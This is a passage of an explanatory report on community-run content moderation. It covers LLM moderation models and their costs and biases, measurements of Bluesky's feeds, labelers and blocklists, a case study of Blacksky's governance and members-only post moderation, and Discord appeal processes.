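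A written policy could fix part of the problem that the Twitch audit found, where a filter blocked any sentence containing certain words. The policy can allow a group's members to use a slur about themselves, but the model then has to work out from the post who is speaking and with what intent. CoPE's training left out rules about an author's intentions. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only on US English, did no fairness audit across demographic groups, and warn that it may have inherited biases from its base model. Samory's and Chou's teams also used only English, without separate scores for dialects, and Majumdar and colleagues leave bias to future work. So a group whose members write in African American English, for example, would have to test for dialect bias itself, perhaps by comparing error rates on harmless posts in the dialect and in standard English.

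Labelling the 4,000 posts once with the full written policy cost Majumdar and colleagues about $49 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6. At those rates, a community with 1,000 posts a day would pay roughly $370 to $470 a month, or less if most posts were short texts. Open-weight models avoid the fee but need a machine to run on. CoPE answers in under a fifth of a second on an A100, a data-centre processor. Its makers recommend an L40S card, which they call consumer-grade, although Nvidia sells it for data centres. CoPE should also fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, because its 9 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes at the usual precision. ModQ is cheaper, since Samory and colleagues could train it in about five hours on a mid-range gaming card. Somebody also has to maintain the machine and update the software, and none of the studies counted that work.

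### Whose judgement the scores measure

These scores all measure agreement with someone's judgements, but none of the studies used the judgements of a marginalised community applying its own rules. CoPE's makers wrote the policies and settled the doubtful labels. ModQ learned from the moderators of Reddit and Lemmy communities, regardless of who they were. The two Bluesky comparisons used the company's definitions, and a few researchers checked the labels.

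Scoring a model against moderators' past decisions could hide the errors that lead people to want their own tools. Suppose a forum's moderators tend to remove Black members' comments as uncivil when they are only blunt. A model that copies those decisions would score higher than one that left the comments up. Samory and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with past decisions to find inconsistent or biased moderation. That could expose a moderator who ignores the written rule, but not a bias that all the moderators share, since the model would have learned it too.

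A fairer test would have several community members independently label posts from their own space under their own rule. The members would need to see the conversation around each post, which the Bluesky researchers could not. As in Wikibench, the group would record where members disagreed, and could then score the model only on the posts they agreed about. If the model did well on those but flagged many of the disputed posts, the group could still use it with an instruction to leave such posts alone.

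## Measurements of community feeds and labels on Bluesky

In the moderation experiments, researchers ran models over stored posts, and no user saw the results. On Bluesky, outsiders run feeds and labelers for real users, and most of the records are public, so researchers can count the tools and partly measure how much people use them.

### The working parts

A personal data server stores each Bluesky account's posts, likes and follows. Bluesky, another organisation or the user can run this server. A relay collects new records from many of these servers and combines them into a single public stream, called the firehose. An index, which Bluesky calls an AppView, reads the stream, keeps a searchable copy and answers requests from users' apps.

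Feed generators and labelers also read the stream, but they run separately from the index. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a feed that recommends academic papers, describes how Bluesky loads such a feed. When a user opens it, Bluesky looks up the feed's server and sends it a request with a token that identifies the user. The server returns an ordered list of post identifiers, and the user sees the posts in the Bluesky app.

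A label is a short signed statement that, according to the AT Protocol specification, consists mainly of a source, a subject and a value, such as the labeler's identity, the address of a post and the word "spam". The labeler also publishes a definition of each label, which suggests hiding the post, covering it with a warning or doing nothing until the user chooses, but a label cannot delete anything.

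Bluesky hardcodes its own moderation service into its app, so every user of the app gets it automatically, and stacks community labelers on top. The company explained this setup when it opened labelling to outsiders in 2024. Users can change what most of the service's labels do, but many people never change them. According to Singh and colleagues, the app by default hides posts that Bluesky has labelled as porn, spam, rude or threatening. It only puts a warning on posts labelled intolerant, meaning they discriminate against a protected group, and on those labelled sexual, graphic or self-harm. It shows nudity and sexual art as normal.

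### One post, from publication to a warning

Suppose people recovering from eating disorders run a labeler whose "diet talk" label covers a post with a warning. A man who has never heard of them posts, "Day 12 on 800 calories. Feeling amazing."

His data server stores the post, the relay adds it to the stream, and the index copies it. Within seconds his followers can read it. The group's labeler also receives the stream, and its software detects the word "calories" and queues the post for review. At twenty past nine a volunteer reads it and applies the label. The index collects the label and stores it with the post's address.

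At ten a member of the group opens a cookery feed that somebody else runs. The post matches the feed's keyword rule, so the feed's server includes the post's identifier in the list it returns. Her app has sent the index the list of labelers she subscribes to, so the index returns the post with the "diet talk" label attached. The app checks her settings and covers the post with a warning, which she can tap to read the post.

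Someone who does not subscribe to the labeler sees the post uncovered in the same feed, and the copy on the man's server is unchanged. The member would also have seen it uncovered at ten past nine, because posts can appear before a labeler decides whether to label them.

### Counting feeds

Balduf and colleagues found tens of thousands of active feeds in a 2024 paper that Singh and colleagues describe as the first large-scale analysis of Bluesky's community feeds and labels. In January 2026, Zhou, Wang and Zhang searched 33 million accounts and found 88,302 working feeds made by 41,955 people (*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, 2026).

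The protocol does not record who opens or pins a feed, so the researchers used likes as a stand-in for subscribers. No one had liked 39,233 of the feeds. Among the rest, 77% had ten likes or fewer, only 121 had more than 1,000, and the most popular had 50,757. The researchers' median of three likes excludes feeds with none. The median for all feeds would probably be one.

A small feed may still be useful. If nine speakers of a minority language find each other's posts through a feed, it has given them what they wanted, even if none of them ever liked it. The census is better evidence about feeds' influence than about their usefulness. Very few community feeds reach enough people to change what Bluesky's users in general see.

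About two-thirds of the feeds contained no recent post by their own creator. Posts in the other third drew more likes, reposts and replies (a median of about 12 per post, against 1.6). Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that creators who build communities get livelier feeds. Lively feeds could also lead their creators to post, since people are more likely to join in where there is already a conversation.

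The tools behind the feeds are much more concentrated than the feeds themselves. Bluesky's main app has no way to create a feed, so most creators rely on a few outside services. SkyFeed, one of these services, hosted 85% of all feeds in 2024. If it had closed that year, most feeds would presumably have stopped working, no matter how many people had created them. Most feeds match keywords. While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most-liked feed on the platform. They point out that it resembles the central recommendation systems that custom feeds were meant to replace.

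### Counting labels

Balduf and colleagues found that within two months of opening, community labelers were issuing most of the labels on Bluesky. Many of these labels tagged posts or people instead of filtering anything. One labeler from November 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison wrote about, marked users who had attended private schools with the school's name and annual fees. Only subscribers could see the labels, but some of the people labelled were unhappy about it. The labeler's maker included pupils on scholarships, reasoning that they too benefit later from attending such schools. Appeals reach labelers as reports, which Bluesky does not require them to accept, so a person who objects to a label may have nobody to complain to.

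For *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026), Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues collected every label they could find up to April 2025. The 307 active labelers had produced 34.5 million community labels, nearly three-quarters of the total, and Bluesky's own services had produced 12.3 million.

That share doesn't measure how many people the labels affect. Bluesky's labels affect almost everyone who uses its app, while a community label affects only people who subscribe to its labeler. A few automated labelers could also account for much of the total. *AT-Proto Label Services*, a developer's guide, gives a limit of 50,000 labels a day for an outside labeler. If that limit applied throughout, two automated labelers could have issued all 34.5 million in the thirteen months after the system opened.

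Subscriptions to labelers are private. This protects users, since subscribing to a labeler for abuse survivors, for example, would reveal a lot about someone. The privacy also means that outside researchers cannot tell whether 307 labelers serve millions of people or a few thousand, or whether one labeler has most of the audience. The nearest comparison is shared blocklists, whose subscriptions are public. The 100 most popular blocklists account for two-thirds of subscribers.

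### Who runs the tools, and whether they help

A labeler is an ordinary account with a service address attached, and a feed is a record in its creator's account. Neither has a field for whether the operator belongs to the community the tool concerns, and names and descriptions are poor clues. A labeler that marks trans users' accounts could be run by trans people who want to find each other or by someone who wants to harass them, and its labels would look the same in a dataset. Researchers could guess operators' race or sexuality from their posts, but that would mean profiling the people the tools are supposed to protect.

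Interviews can help identify tools built by communities that lack power elsewhere, though the existing ones had a different purpose. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators, whose subjects ranged from art and gaming to science and news, and distinguished those who mainly deliver content from those who want to build a community. They did not ask which communities lack power elsewhere. Sokoto and colleagues mention that many of Bluesky's early users came from marginalised groups escaping harassment, so some of the tools are probably theirs, but nobody has published a figure.

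Counts also do not show whether members are safer. To find that out, researchers would need to know what abuse subscribers would have seen without a tool, how much they saw before a label arrived, and whether they stayed on the platform. The closest measurement on Bluesky is of a change the company made itself. In October 2025, it began to put replies that its software classified as toxic, spammy or off-topic behind an extra click, and daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. People probably saw fewer nasty replies, but some may have stopped reporting for other reasons. Bluesky gives no breakdown by group, so a community that gets a particular kind of coded abuse might have benefited much less.

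*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) argues that feed generators and labelers let researchers study moderation and recommendation under real conditions without the platform's help. For example, researchers could run a better test by switching on a labeler for a random half of the volunteers from one community and having all of them report each week on the abuse they met. The community would have to want the experiment, and the other half would have to do without the labeler for a while.

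### Bluesky's own moderation service

The company's default service is easier to study, because its labels are public and it applies them to everyone. Singh and colleagues retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million of the labels it issued in 2025. Ninety per cent of these were for porn or sexual content. The labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", which deal with how people treat each other, made up only 2.5%. In practice, the service is mostly a filter for sexual images, which leaves a lot of room for community labelers.

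To check its accuracy, the team judged about 111 posts for each of nine labels and agreed with Bluesky that 83.7% were harmful. It agreed with every porn label, 89% of threat labels, 67% of intolerance labels and about half of rudeness labels. The overall figure understates how often the service is right because the team sampled every label equally, and it would be about 95% if weighted by how often Bluesky uses each label. But the errors are concentrated in the labels that matter most in arguments about race, gender or politics, and "rude" is one of the labels that hide a post by default.

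The share of harmful posts that the service catches is less certain. It caught six of the 27 in the team's random sample, but with so few harmful posts, the true share could be from about 10% to 40%.

Bluesky also runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with demands from national authorities. The app applies them to people who connect from those countries, and users cannot switch them off or change their effect. Unlike the main service, these labelers do not publish definitions of their labels. Singh and colleagues found no labels from India's or Russia's. Turkey's had hidden 25 accounts and six posts, Germany's two accounts and 66 posts, and Brazil's had issued 16 labels. Some labels came days or weeks after the post, and a few of Germany's came nearly a year later, which suggests that the company acts when an authority asks. These numbers are tiny beside the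 millions of porn labels, but 25 hidden accounts could matter a great deal to a minority in conflict with its government. The counts do not show whose accounts they were.

Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 lists 16.49 million labels, 95% of them applied by software. Singh and colleagues counted 18.3 million in the public stream. Most of the difference is probably due to about two million removed accounts, which the stream records as labels and the company reports separately.

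The report gives no figures for outside labelers, their labels or their subscribers. It mentions outside labelers only in its plans for 2026, when the company intends to "revisit" third-party moderation services and give communities more power. Because Bluesky runs the index that delivers labels to its app, it can work out which users subscribe to which labelers. It could publish a subscriber total for each large labeler without identifying anyone, and researchers would learn more from that than from another count of labels.

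### Where control stays

The protocol divides the work among separate services, which have unequal power. The table shows what happens when the operator of each service refuses to carry an account or marks it as unwelcome.

| Part | Effect on the account |
|---|---|
| Personal data server | It disappears from every app until its owner moves to another server |
| Relay | Services that depend on this relay stop receiving its new posts |
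| Index | It disappears from the apps that use this index |
| Labeler | Subscribers' apps hide, cover or mark it, according to their settings |
| Feed generator | It is missing from that feed |

Communities mostly run the last two. The developer's notes *labels*, which draw on an explanation by Bluesky's Paul Frazee, call removal by the data server the nuclear option and say it is for illegal content and abuse of the network. But Bluesky's 2024 explanation says that the operators of servers, relays and indexes have "ultimate discretion" over what they carry.

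**Hosting.** Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024. The transparency report says that people run thousands of independent servers and that third parties host the majority, which probably means the majority of servers, not accounts. Users can move their data to an independent server, but Rodericks (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing the moderation inbox* that, until recently, Bluesky had no way to contact those users about its moderation decisions. Since October 2026, anyone who uses the Bluesky app has been able to see and appeal most of these decisions there.

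According to *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), relay operators control who belongs to the network by choosing which servers their relays collect from. The protocol doesn't fix this choice, so an operator can change it. Anyone may run a rival relay, but *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that a relay covering the whole network needs substantial computing power, while a data server for a few people needs only a little storage.

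The index also limits outside labelers to 50,000 labels a day. Bluesky's own service, which has no such cap, averaged about 45,000 a day in 2025, so few volunteer groups would reach the limit in ordinary use. It could stop a labeler that tried to mark every AI-generated picture or faced a sudden wave of spam.

Communities can build better feeds and labelers, but Bluesky decides what people see before they look for them. One of Zhou's interviewees complained that the app's list of feeds showed new users the same ones as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Bluesky's own Discover feed also learns from clicks and views. Another interviewee said the company had recently begun to share such data with feed developers, but only those who can program are likely to benefit.

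The company does consult users about its rules. In 2025 it invited comments on new community guidelines and received more than 14,000 submissions.

**Legal duties.** Bluesky received 1,470 legal requests in 2025, up from 238 the year before, and 196 of them asked it to take something down. When a Mississippi law required age checks that Bluesky had not yet built, the company blocked the whole state from August until December 2025. People there could not use community feeds or labelers through the app either. Bluesky's rules and labels cover only its own app. Its *Community Guidelines* (2025) state that other apps on the protocol set their own terms. Those apps may ignore Bluesky's labels, including the country-specific ones, but their operators would then have to deal with the same governments, probably with fewer lawyers.

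*The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), about a platform that astronomers run on the protocol, is more hopeful. It argues that if Bluesky turned against its users, they could move their data to new hosts and carry on in a copy of the app. The protocol does make this possible, unlike anything on Facebook or X. But a marginalised community would need somebody to pay for the new servers and index, and enough members to move at about the same time that they still had people to talk to. A group such as Blacksky, which already runs its own moderation, would be better able to try this than one that has only a keyword feed on somebody else's tool.

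## Case report: how Blacksky built and governs its own moderation

Blacksky also began as a feed on somebody else's platform. Rudy Fraser, a technologist and community organiser who grew up in Queens, New York, launched it in 2023 to help Black users of Bluesky find each other. By August 2026 his company, Blacksky Algorithms, had its own app, stored members' accounts on its own servers and moderated posts that Bluesky could not see. Rishi Balakrishnan, one of the company's engineers, writes in *Introducing Acorn* (2026) that nobody planned this expansion and that each step met a need members had at the time. Most of the detailed accounts of Blacksky come from its own staff.

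### From one feed to a separate app

Running a feed already meant making judgements about the community. Elsewhere on Bluesky, when many people quote a post but few respond to it in other ways, they are usually mocking it. Fraser noticed that on Blacksky this pattern usually meant people were answering a question, so he built it into the trending feed. He also had the feed leave out posts about Pokémon because he did not want to see many of them. Balakrishnan told both stories on a podcast hosted by two of Bluesky's staff, Ray and Garnett, in *Blacksky As a Service*.

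Blacksky next made a mute list, which lets users hide a whole set of accounts at once, to protect its community from harassers. In an early article on moderation, Fraser admitted that he was no expert in trust and safety, the industry's term for moderation and abuse prevention, but said he had been Black all his life and online for 85% of it. After Bluesky opened labeling to outsiders in 2024, Blacksky set up a labeler so that the community could define its own policies.

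One of Blacksky's labels covers misogynoir, which combines racism and sexism against Black women. According to Blacksky's documentation, a Black user who reclaims a slur among friends is not harassing anyone, and neither is someone who quotes a slur to condemn it. Twitch's AutoMod could not make this distinction. Fraser told the New Yorker that software can alert the team whenever a slur appears in a username, profile or post, which leaves people to judge the context. A label cannot delete a post, so Blacksky also controls access to its feeds. A feature called "Banned from TV" stops a blocked account from loading them, though the account's owner could presumably find the same public posts elsewhere.

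Members also wanted to keep their accounts with a service they trusted to protect them, so Blacksky began hosting data. In New Public's *Social media's next evolution*, Fraser compares hosts to countries, where different rules apply across a border that a traveller may not notice. Blacksky then built its own index. While it relied on Bluesky's, an account that Bluesky removed would presumably have disappeared from Blacksky too.

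In 2026 a flood of malicious traffic disrupted Bluesky, and TechCrunch reported that Blacksky kept working, which is good independent evidence that its servers are separate. Its moderation is less independent, although Balakrishnan calls the whole stack completely independent. If Blacksky's documentation is current, its feed automatically drops any post that Bluesky's automated system has labelled, so Bluesky's mistakes would carry over. For example, Bluesky mislabelled posts protesting against the erasure of slavery's history as self-harm, and those posts would have disappeared from a feed made for Black users.

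Blacksky's size depends on what one counts. Its press page quotes reports from early 2025 of 350,000 visitors a month (Bloomberg) and a six-person moderation team (WIRED). In August 2026, Rando claimed more than three million community members in *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference*. In its *Founding Engineer* job advert, updated in September, the company mentions "more than two million users" and says that tens of thousands of people have moved their accounts to its servers. Millions may have opened one of the feeds at some point, but far fewer have moved their accounts.

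### The People's Assembly

Blacksky consults its members through its People's Assembly. The assembly uses Polis, open-source software in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups.

Blacksky's community guidelines took effect in January 2025 and were revised that October. According to the guidelines, 645 members gave input through the Assembly. That is about one for every 540 of the monthly visitors Bloomberg reported, and the guidelines do not describe how those members compared with everyone else. Still, the rules differ from a typical company policy. Only Black people may post, a group the guidelines define broadly to include people from all parts of the diaspora and people of mixed race who identify as Black. The rules forbid internalised anti-Blackness, discrimination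 by skin tone and "diaspora wars", meaning posts that set Black communities against each other.

Members can appeal most decisions. A different moderator reviews the case, and Blacksky aims to reply within seven days. But moderators permanently ban, without appeal, anyone they judge to be pretending to be Black, as well as white supremacists, people who make severe threats and those who post child sexual abuse material. An appeal would seem most useful to people accused of pretending to be Black, because a mistake would shut out someone for whom the space exists. Moderators can usually see whether a post contains a threat, but it is much harder to tell from an account whether its owner is Black.

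The Assembly has also settled some disputes by giving people a choice. Members disagreed widely about how Blacksky should use AI, and after votes and discussion the company added settings that let each member decide how much contact to have with AI features. According to Rando, many of the current moderation labels also came from the Assembly. In *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*, Lauwerends (2026), who leads Blacksky's trust and safety work, reports a recently added label for digital blackface, which covers both non-Black people posing as Black online and their use of images of Black people to express their own feelings.

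### The vote on members-only posts

Members had told the Assembly that they wanted posts only the community could read. They could not settle through individual settings how these posts would be moderated. Bluesky's moderators would have no access to them, so Blacksky would have to do all the moderation itself. Marisa Rando, Blacksky's head of product, set out three ways to do this in *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts* and invited members to vote.

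Blacksky planned to use machine learning to predict whether an image or video broke its rules. The team would compare open-source moderation models, publish the results and adapt a model to the community. It would test the software on about 100,000 photos and videos, roughly what members upload in a month. It planned tests in March and April 2026, with changes to the software's confidence threshold, before a launch in May. Members could appeal any label. Blacksky promised not to give their data to third parties or use it to train generative AI.

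Members would apply to become peer moderators, and those chosen would get a badge and training. Ordinary members' reports go to the trust and safety team, but a peer moderator's report would immediately label the post with the reason the moderator selected. Staff would check a small random sample of these labels each week, and the post's author could appeal. Rando estimated that ten to fifteen moderators would be enough.

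**Both.** Software would do some of the work and volunteers would help to correct it.

In the proposal, Rando argued that machine learning was the most efficient way to grow and would protect moderators, who already saw large amounts of harassment and abuse every day. She conceded that peer moderation would give the community the most control.

Ten to fifteen people seems too few for the volume. Reviewing 100,000 items a month would mean about 220 a day for each of fifteen people, or about 330 for each of ten. Peer moderators would more likely label whatever they came across, and harmful images could stay up until somebody saw them. Software could check everything, but the proposal described using it only for images and video. Many of Blacksky's most distinctive rules concern what people write, and experiments with moderation models suggest that context matters most there. Moderating text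 would presumably still depend on members' reports.

### What happened next

Rando's August article says that members-only posts have launched. People with a blacksky.app handle and people on the Blacksky feed can see them. MIT Media Lab's *Who Moderates?* (2026), an announcement for a talk by Balakrishnan, says that the number of posts "required automating enforcement", so software took over at least a large part of enforcement.

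It is unclear whether the members chose this. Blacksky's Assembly page for the vote shows the proposal but no result, and neither Rando's August article nor Lauwerends's September one gives a tally. Members may have voted for machine learning or for the mixed system, and none of these sources shows how many took part.

How the software works is also mostly unknown. The announcement describes a pipeline that enforces Blacksky's own guidelines and contrasts it with mainstream systems that mistake African American English for abuse. The pipeline could use a model that takes the guidelines as input, or a classifier that the team adjusted using Blacksky's posts. The announcement does not name the model or give its error rates.

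Blacksky's team promised to publish the error rates in a quarterly transparency report, with the first due in August 2026 and the second in December. Each report was supposed to show how many labels the software had applied in total and in each category, what percentage human moderators had removed, and how many images the software had judged correctly. Blacksky does not appear to have published the August report. Neither that report nor the results of the two test rounds, which the team also promised to share, is on the company's list of publications, though the list is incomplete. Lauwerends's article on safety contains no accuracy figures.

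The missing report matters more here than for most of Bluesky. Singh and colleagues could check Bluesky's labels because both the labels and the posts were public. Outsiders cannot do the same for members-only posts, which stay out of the public stream, so members have to rely on the company's figures.

Even the promised report would not have shown how many harmful images the software misses, because people can remove labels only from images that have them. To estimate that number, Blacksky would need people to check a random sample of unlabelled images. Most would be harmless, so this should be one of the less distressing jobs in moderation.

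### Tools for the moderators

Blacksky has thought more about its moderators than most people who write about moderation have. The moderators' software started from Ozone, Bluesky's open-source program. It lets them apply labels, add accounts to the mute list and ban people from the feeds on one screen.

A moderator begins by checking in with themselves and deciding how much to take on. The session has a set end point and shows progress towards it. The software prompts people to have water and a snack, according to Ray. Balakrishnan designed this after watching Lauwerends work and reading research warning that moderators can get into a rhythm of going through report after report without noticing the effect on them. He wanted to interrupt that rhythm. Moderators can also tag a colleague for a second opinion on a difficult case, and the community's policies stay visible beside the reports.

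These ideas are sensible and easy to copy. Blacksky has not shown whether they help its moderators stay longer or feel better, and a check-in cannot reduce the backlog of reports.

The software also shows moderators whether a person posts on the feed, keeps their account on Blacksky's servers or has a recognised role in the community. This helps them distinguish a member having a bad day from a stranger who came to cause trouble, but it could also make them lenient towards people they know. The records behind it identify members of a Black community and their roles in it, which would interest harassers and perhaps police. Blacksky's guidelines promise to collect as little data as possible and to resist surveillance by law enforcement. Those promises will be hard to reconcile with these records as they grow.

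### Acorn: offering the system to others

Balakrishnan acknowledges that every step took engineering skill, and he does not want other communities to need it. Acorn, which Blacksky launched in 2026, gives them feeds, moderation tools, member badges and an app with their own branding. A group can start with one or two pieces and add more as it grows. The company wants to make starting a community as easy as starting a Reddit forum, and Balakrishnan kept technical terms such as "relay" and "labeler" off the front page. Other communities also get the improvements Blacksky makes to its own software.

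AllMind AI's *As X shuts down Communities, Acorn debuts an alternative*, a summary of TechCrunch's launch report, lists Latinsky and Medsky among Acorn's first users and gives a typical price of $100 to $150 a month. Blacksky's *Acorn* page now lists $299 a month for up to 1,500 active members, rising to $1,199 for 7,000 to 15,000. At the lowest listed price, a support group of 50 people would pay about $6 each per month, although Blacksky also offers custom plans. That is far cheaper than hiring an engineer, but expensive for a group that can get a Facebook page free.

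Acorn also puts Blacksky in the position that Bluesky once held towards it. Blacksky's moderation is the default for every community that uses Acorn, and Balakrishnan says that a group opposed to it may not be a good fit. He also says that Blacksky is just a service provider, and that the company is still working through this tension. Communities may set their own membership criteria and rules, but only within Blacksky's framework. A Latine group that wanted a different rule on colourism, for example, would have to negotiate with a company whose Assembly was set up for a different community.

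### Money and final authority

Blacksky's early work relied on small donations. In about March 2025, the project's donation accounts on Open Collective's *Blacksky* page showed that it had raised $40,625 from 733 contributions and spent $26,427. Donations that month had reached 15% of an $8,000 goal.

Even the full goal would not cover the salary for one engineer, advertised in September at $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, plus 2% of the company. Other support has come from Fraser's fellowships at Harvard and the Mozilla Foundation, a 2025 grant for one of his software tools and a place in a 2026 programme for payment projects. Subscribers also pay fees, as do communities on Acorn. Open Collective's accounts cover only donations, so they do not show how much the other sources bring in. At least some moderators are volunteers.

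Few communities could have followed the same route. Fraser could write the software himself and was well placed to win fellowships. He also benefited from work that Bluesky gave away, including the AT Protocol and Ozone. He has written about Bluesky's moderation problems, but the two companies mostly seem to cooperate. They have worked together on a shared system for private posts. Bluesky's new chief executive told The Verge that Fraser deserved credit for being the first to prove such a project was possible, and that such projects were getting easier.

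There has been little outside scrutiny of the moderation itself. Much of the press coverage describes Fraser's aims or the number of users. Coghill (2026), in *Reflections from the Trust and Safety Research Conference at Stanford!*, describes a talk on Blacksky's moderation as one of the conference's standouts. This shows that specialists are interested, but Coghill runs Blacksky's community and research work and gives no data. The job advert claims "the most robust protection against misogynoir and anti-Black harassment anywhere online" but gives no measurement.

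atprotocol.dev's *Tech Talk*, which presents PMsky, a rival tool that lets users vote on labels, criticizes labelers, including Blacksky's, for making decisions behind closed doors in small groups. The criticism is partly fair, because Blacksky's members vote on what the labels should be but not on who gets one. However, putting every case to a vote would expose more people to the abuse, and harassers might try to take part.

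Fraser, as chief executive, and whoever holds the company's shares presumably have the last word at Blacksky. Fraser told his nearly 700 donors in January 2025 that Blacksky was becoming a corporation, Blacksky Algorithms, Incorporated. Rando describes it as Black-owned and community-funded, and says this frees it from shareholders' expectations. But the company has shares, as the advert shows, and donating does not appear to earn any. Under the guidelines, major changes "are discussed through" the Assembly, but that wording does not oblige the company to accept a vote.

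Members who disagree can leave, which limits that power. They can move their accounts to another host without losing their followers, and the software is open source so that the community can outlive the company. In 2025 Fraser told WIRED that anyone with enough technical skill could reconstruct Blacksky's archive, then 17 million posts, from public records, except for the moderation actions. A group that broke away would therefore have to redo much of the moderation and would need its own engineers. It would probably also lose the members-only posts, because they never enter the public stream.

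## Evidence on conflict and negotiation between communities

Members of a community can settle a dispute by leaving and building another tool, as a group that broke away from Blacksky would. Communities can also block each other, appeal to a higher body, or rank material by how much rival groups agree on it. Only ranking requires any agreement between rivals, and it doesn't require them to talk to each other.

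### Leaving and building another

Leaving is easiest when the tool is easy to copy, and Bluesky blocklists are very easy to copy. Anyone can make a public list of accounts, and anyone who subscribes to it blocks every account on it. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 blocklists, though a quarter were empty and more than half had no subscribers. They compared the members of every pair of lists that had at least one member and one subscriber, about 140 million pairs. Only 682 pairs overlapped by half or more, and 82 pairs were identical.

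If people often settled disputes by copying a list and changing a few names, there would probably be many more near-duplicates. Most creators seem to start from scratch, perhaps without knowing that a similar list exists. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it would miss copies that have since become too different to match.

Rebuilding a moderation service or a large document collection takes a lot of work, and the people who stay keep the default. The threat of leaving can still put pressure on an owner. In 2023 more than 7,000 Reddit communities went private to protest new fees for outside software. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) cites this protest as an example of volunteers' collective leverage, though the dispute was with the company rather than between communities.

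### Blocking on Bluesky

When one Bluesky user blocks another, neither can see or answer the other's posts. Most platforms keep blocks private. Bluesky makes them public because every server needs a record of a block to enforce it, so researchers can count them.

Sokoto and colleagues downloaded the public records of all 34 million accounts in April 2025 and found 119 million individual blocks. About one in eight users had blocked someone, and more than a quarter had been blocked at least once.

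The paper's finding that blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content means that people with at least one blocker wrote 90.2% of all posts. If a single user blocks a popular newspaper, all of the newspaper's posts count as affected. Nearly everyone who posts a lot has been blocked by someone, but most of their readers still see their posts. At least half of the people with a blocker had only one, and just 0.7% of existing follows had an individual block between the two accounts.

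Lists operate on a much larger scale. Only 2.5% of users subscribed to one, yet the lists produced more than 16 billion blocks, and the people on them wrote two-thirds of all posts. Subscribers also block anyone the creator adds later, usually without noticing. The hundred most popular lists were created by 79 people, so one person's mistake can affect many users. Nearly a third of the listed accounts had never posted anything, and some of these were on lists meant for spammers.

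The researchers had ChatGPT sort the lists by purpose, using their names and descriptions. About 23% dealt with behaviour such as trolling or spam, 8% with kinds of content such as pornography or AI art, and 8% with politics. The rest were mostly too vague to classify. Popular lists were more political. Six of the 15 with the most subscribers had targets such as MAGA accounts, Elon Musk or the far right, and together these six had about 722,000 subscriptions.

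People on the lists posted 73 times as often as people with no blockers and received 450 times as many likes. Toxicity-scoring software also rated their worst posts higher, at an average of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.29. This gap remained when the researchers compared users of similar visibility, a check that matters because people who post more have more chances to write something nasty. Among users with at least ten posts, the lists included 41% of those who leaned left, 40% of those who leaned right and 27% of the rest.

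*Self-Moderation in the Decentralized Era*, by Bono, Liu and colleagues, covers only individual blocks, about 3.3 million from the summer of 2024. The researchers described 427,118 users, each with at least ten posts, mostly in English, by 86 measures such as activity, followers and toxicity. They then trained a model to distinguish users with many blockers from everyone else. At its best, it ranked a heavily blocked user above another user 89% of the time. The number of blocks rose with activity (a correlation of 0.55) and more weakly with toxicity (0.20). Sharing news from unreliable sites made no clear difference.

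The model used behaviour from the whole period, including what people did after they were blocked, so it cannot show what provoked a block. Both studies measured toxicity with the program Detoxify. If it makes the mistakes that auditors found in commercial moderation services, some of the posts it labelled toxic were harmless sentences that named a minority, or contained reclaimed slurs.

### Lists that protect a group and lists that target one

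The clearest example of protection in these studies comes from individual blocks. The most-blocked account belongs to a US journalist known for controversial writing about transgender issues. It had about 9,500 followers, but 78,655 people had blocked it, and many users described its arrival as a threat to Bluesky's culture and safety. Blocking let people avoid the journalist without having to persuade the company to remove anyone, and the journalist could still post to everyone else.

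A list lets a group do this together. If some trans users keep a list of 300 accounts that harass them, a new member can subscribe on her first day instead of encountering each account herself. But one of the harassers could put the trans users on a list called "spam", and Bluesky's software treats both lists the same way. Subscribers to the "spam" list stop seeing the trans users, who may never learn why they get fewer replies. The list is a record in the harasser's account, so they would have to ask the harasser to remove them. It also gives other harassers a public directory of trans users. The protective list can expose them too, since anyone can look up its subscribers.

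Neither study counted how many lists protect a marginalised group or how many target one. As with labelers, doing so would require profiling the people concerned. A community could check for itself how many of its members were on popular lists, and why.

Sokoto and colleagues also estimated how being blocked affects people. Over four weeks, people with more blockers posted more and gained more likes and followers. They suggest that some people react defiantly and that supporters respond by backing them more actively. They conclude that blocking lets users shape their surroundings without silencing others. But a post that suddenly spreads will bring its author both blockers and followers, and adjusting for earlier behaviour cannot fully separate the effect of being blocked from the effect of the post spreading. The finding is also an average, so a disabled artist with 60 followers who depends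 on strangers finding her work could still lose a lot from one popular block list.

### Appealing to a higher body

In *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*, Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 moderators of Discord servers, each with more than 1,000 members. They drew on multi-level governance, in which the platform, its communities and their members all hold some authority, to study how communities handle complaints about their own decisions.

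A typical appeal begins when a bot tells a member that moderators have banned them and explains how to appeal. The member fills in a form that asks why the ban happened and why the moderators should lift it. The moderators look up the offending message, the conversation around it and the member's record, and may question the member further. In most servers the moderators decide as a group, and in some they vote. A few servers exclude the moderator who imposed the penalty. When moderators cannot agree, the server's administrator nearly always decides.

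The moderators mainly wanted to give people a second chance. They distrusted appeals that arrived straight after a ban and took a long appeal as a sign of effort. One member whose appeal succeeded later joined the moderation staff. The process suits a teenager who used a slur without understanding it much better than a Black member banned for reclaiming one, because the form leads her to explain what she did wrong, and moderators tend to reject people who show no regret. Some interviewees acknowledged that staff make mistakes or ban people in retaliation, so a wrongly banned person who refuses to admit fault might still get a hearing.

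Lee and colleagues did not interview anyone who had appealed or study disputes between servers. Most of the servers were about games or online entertainers.

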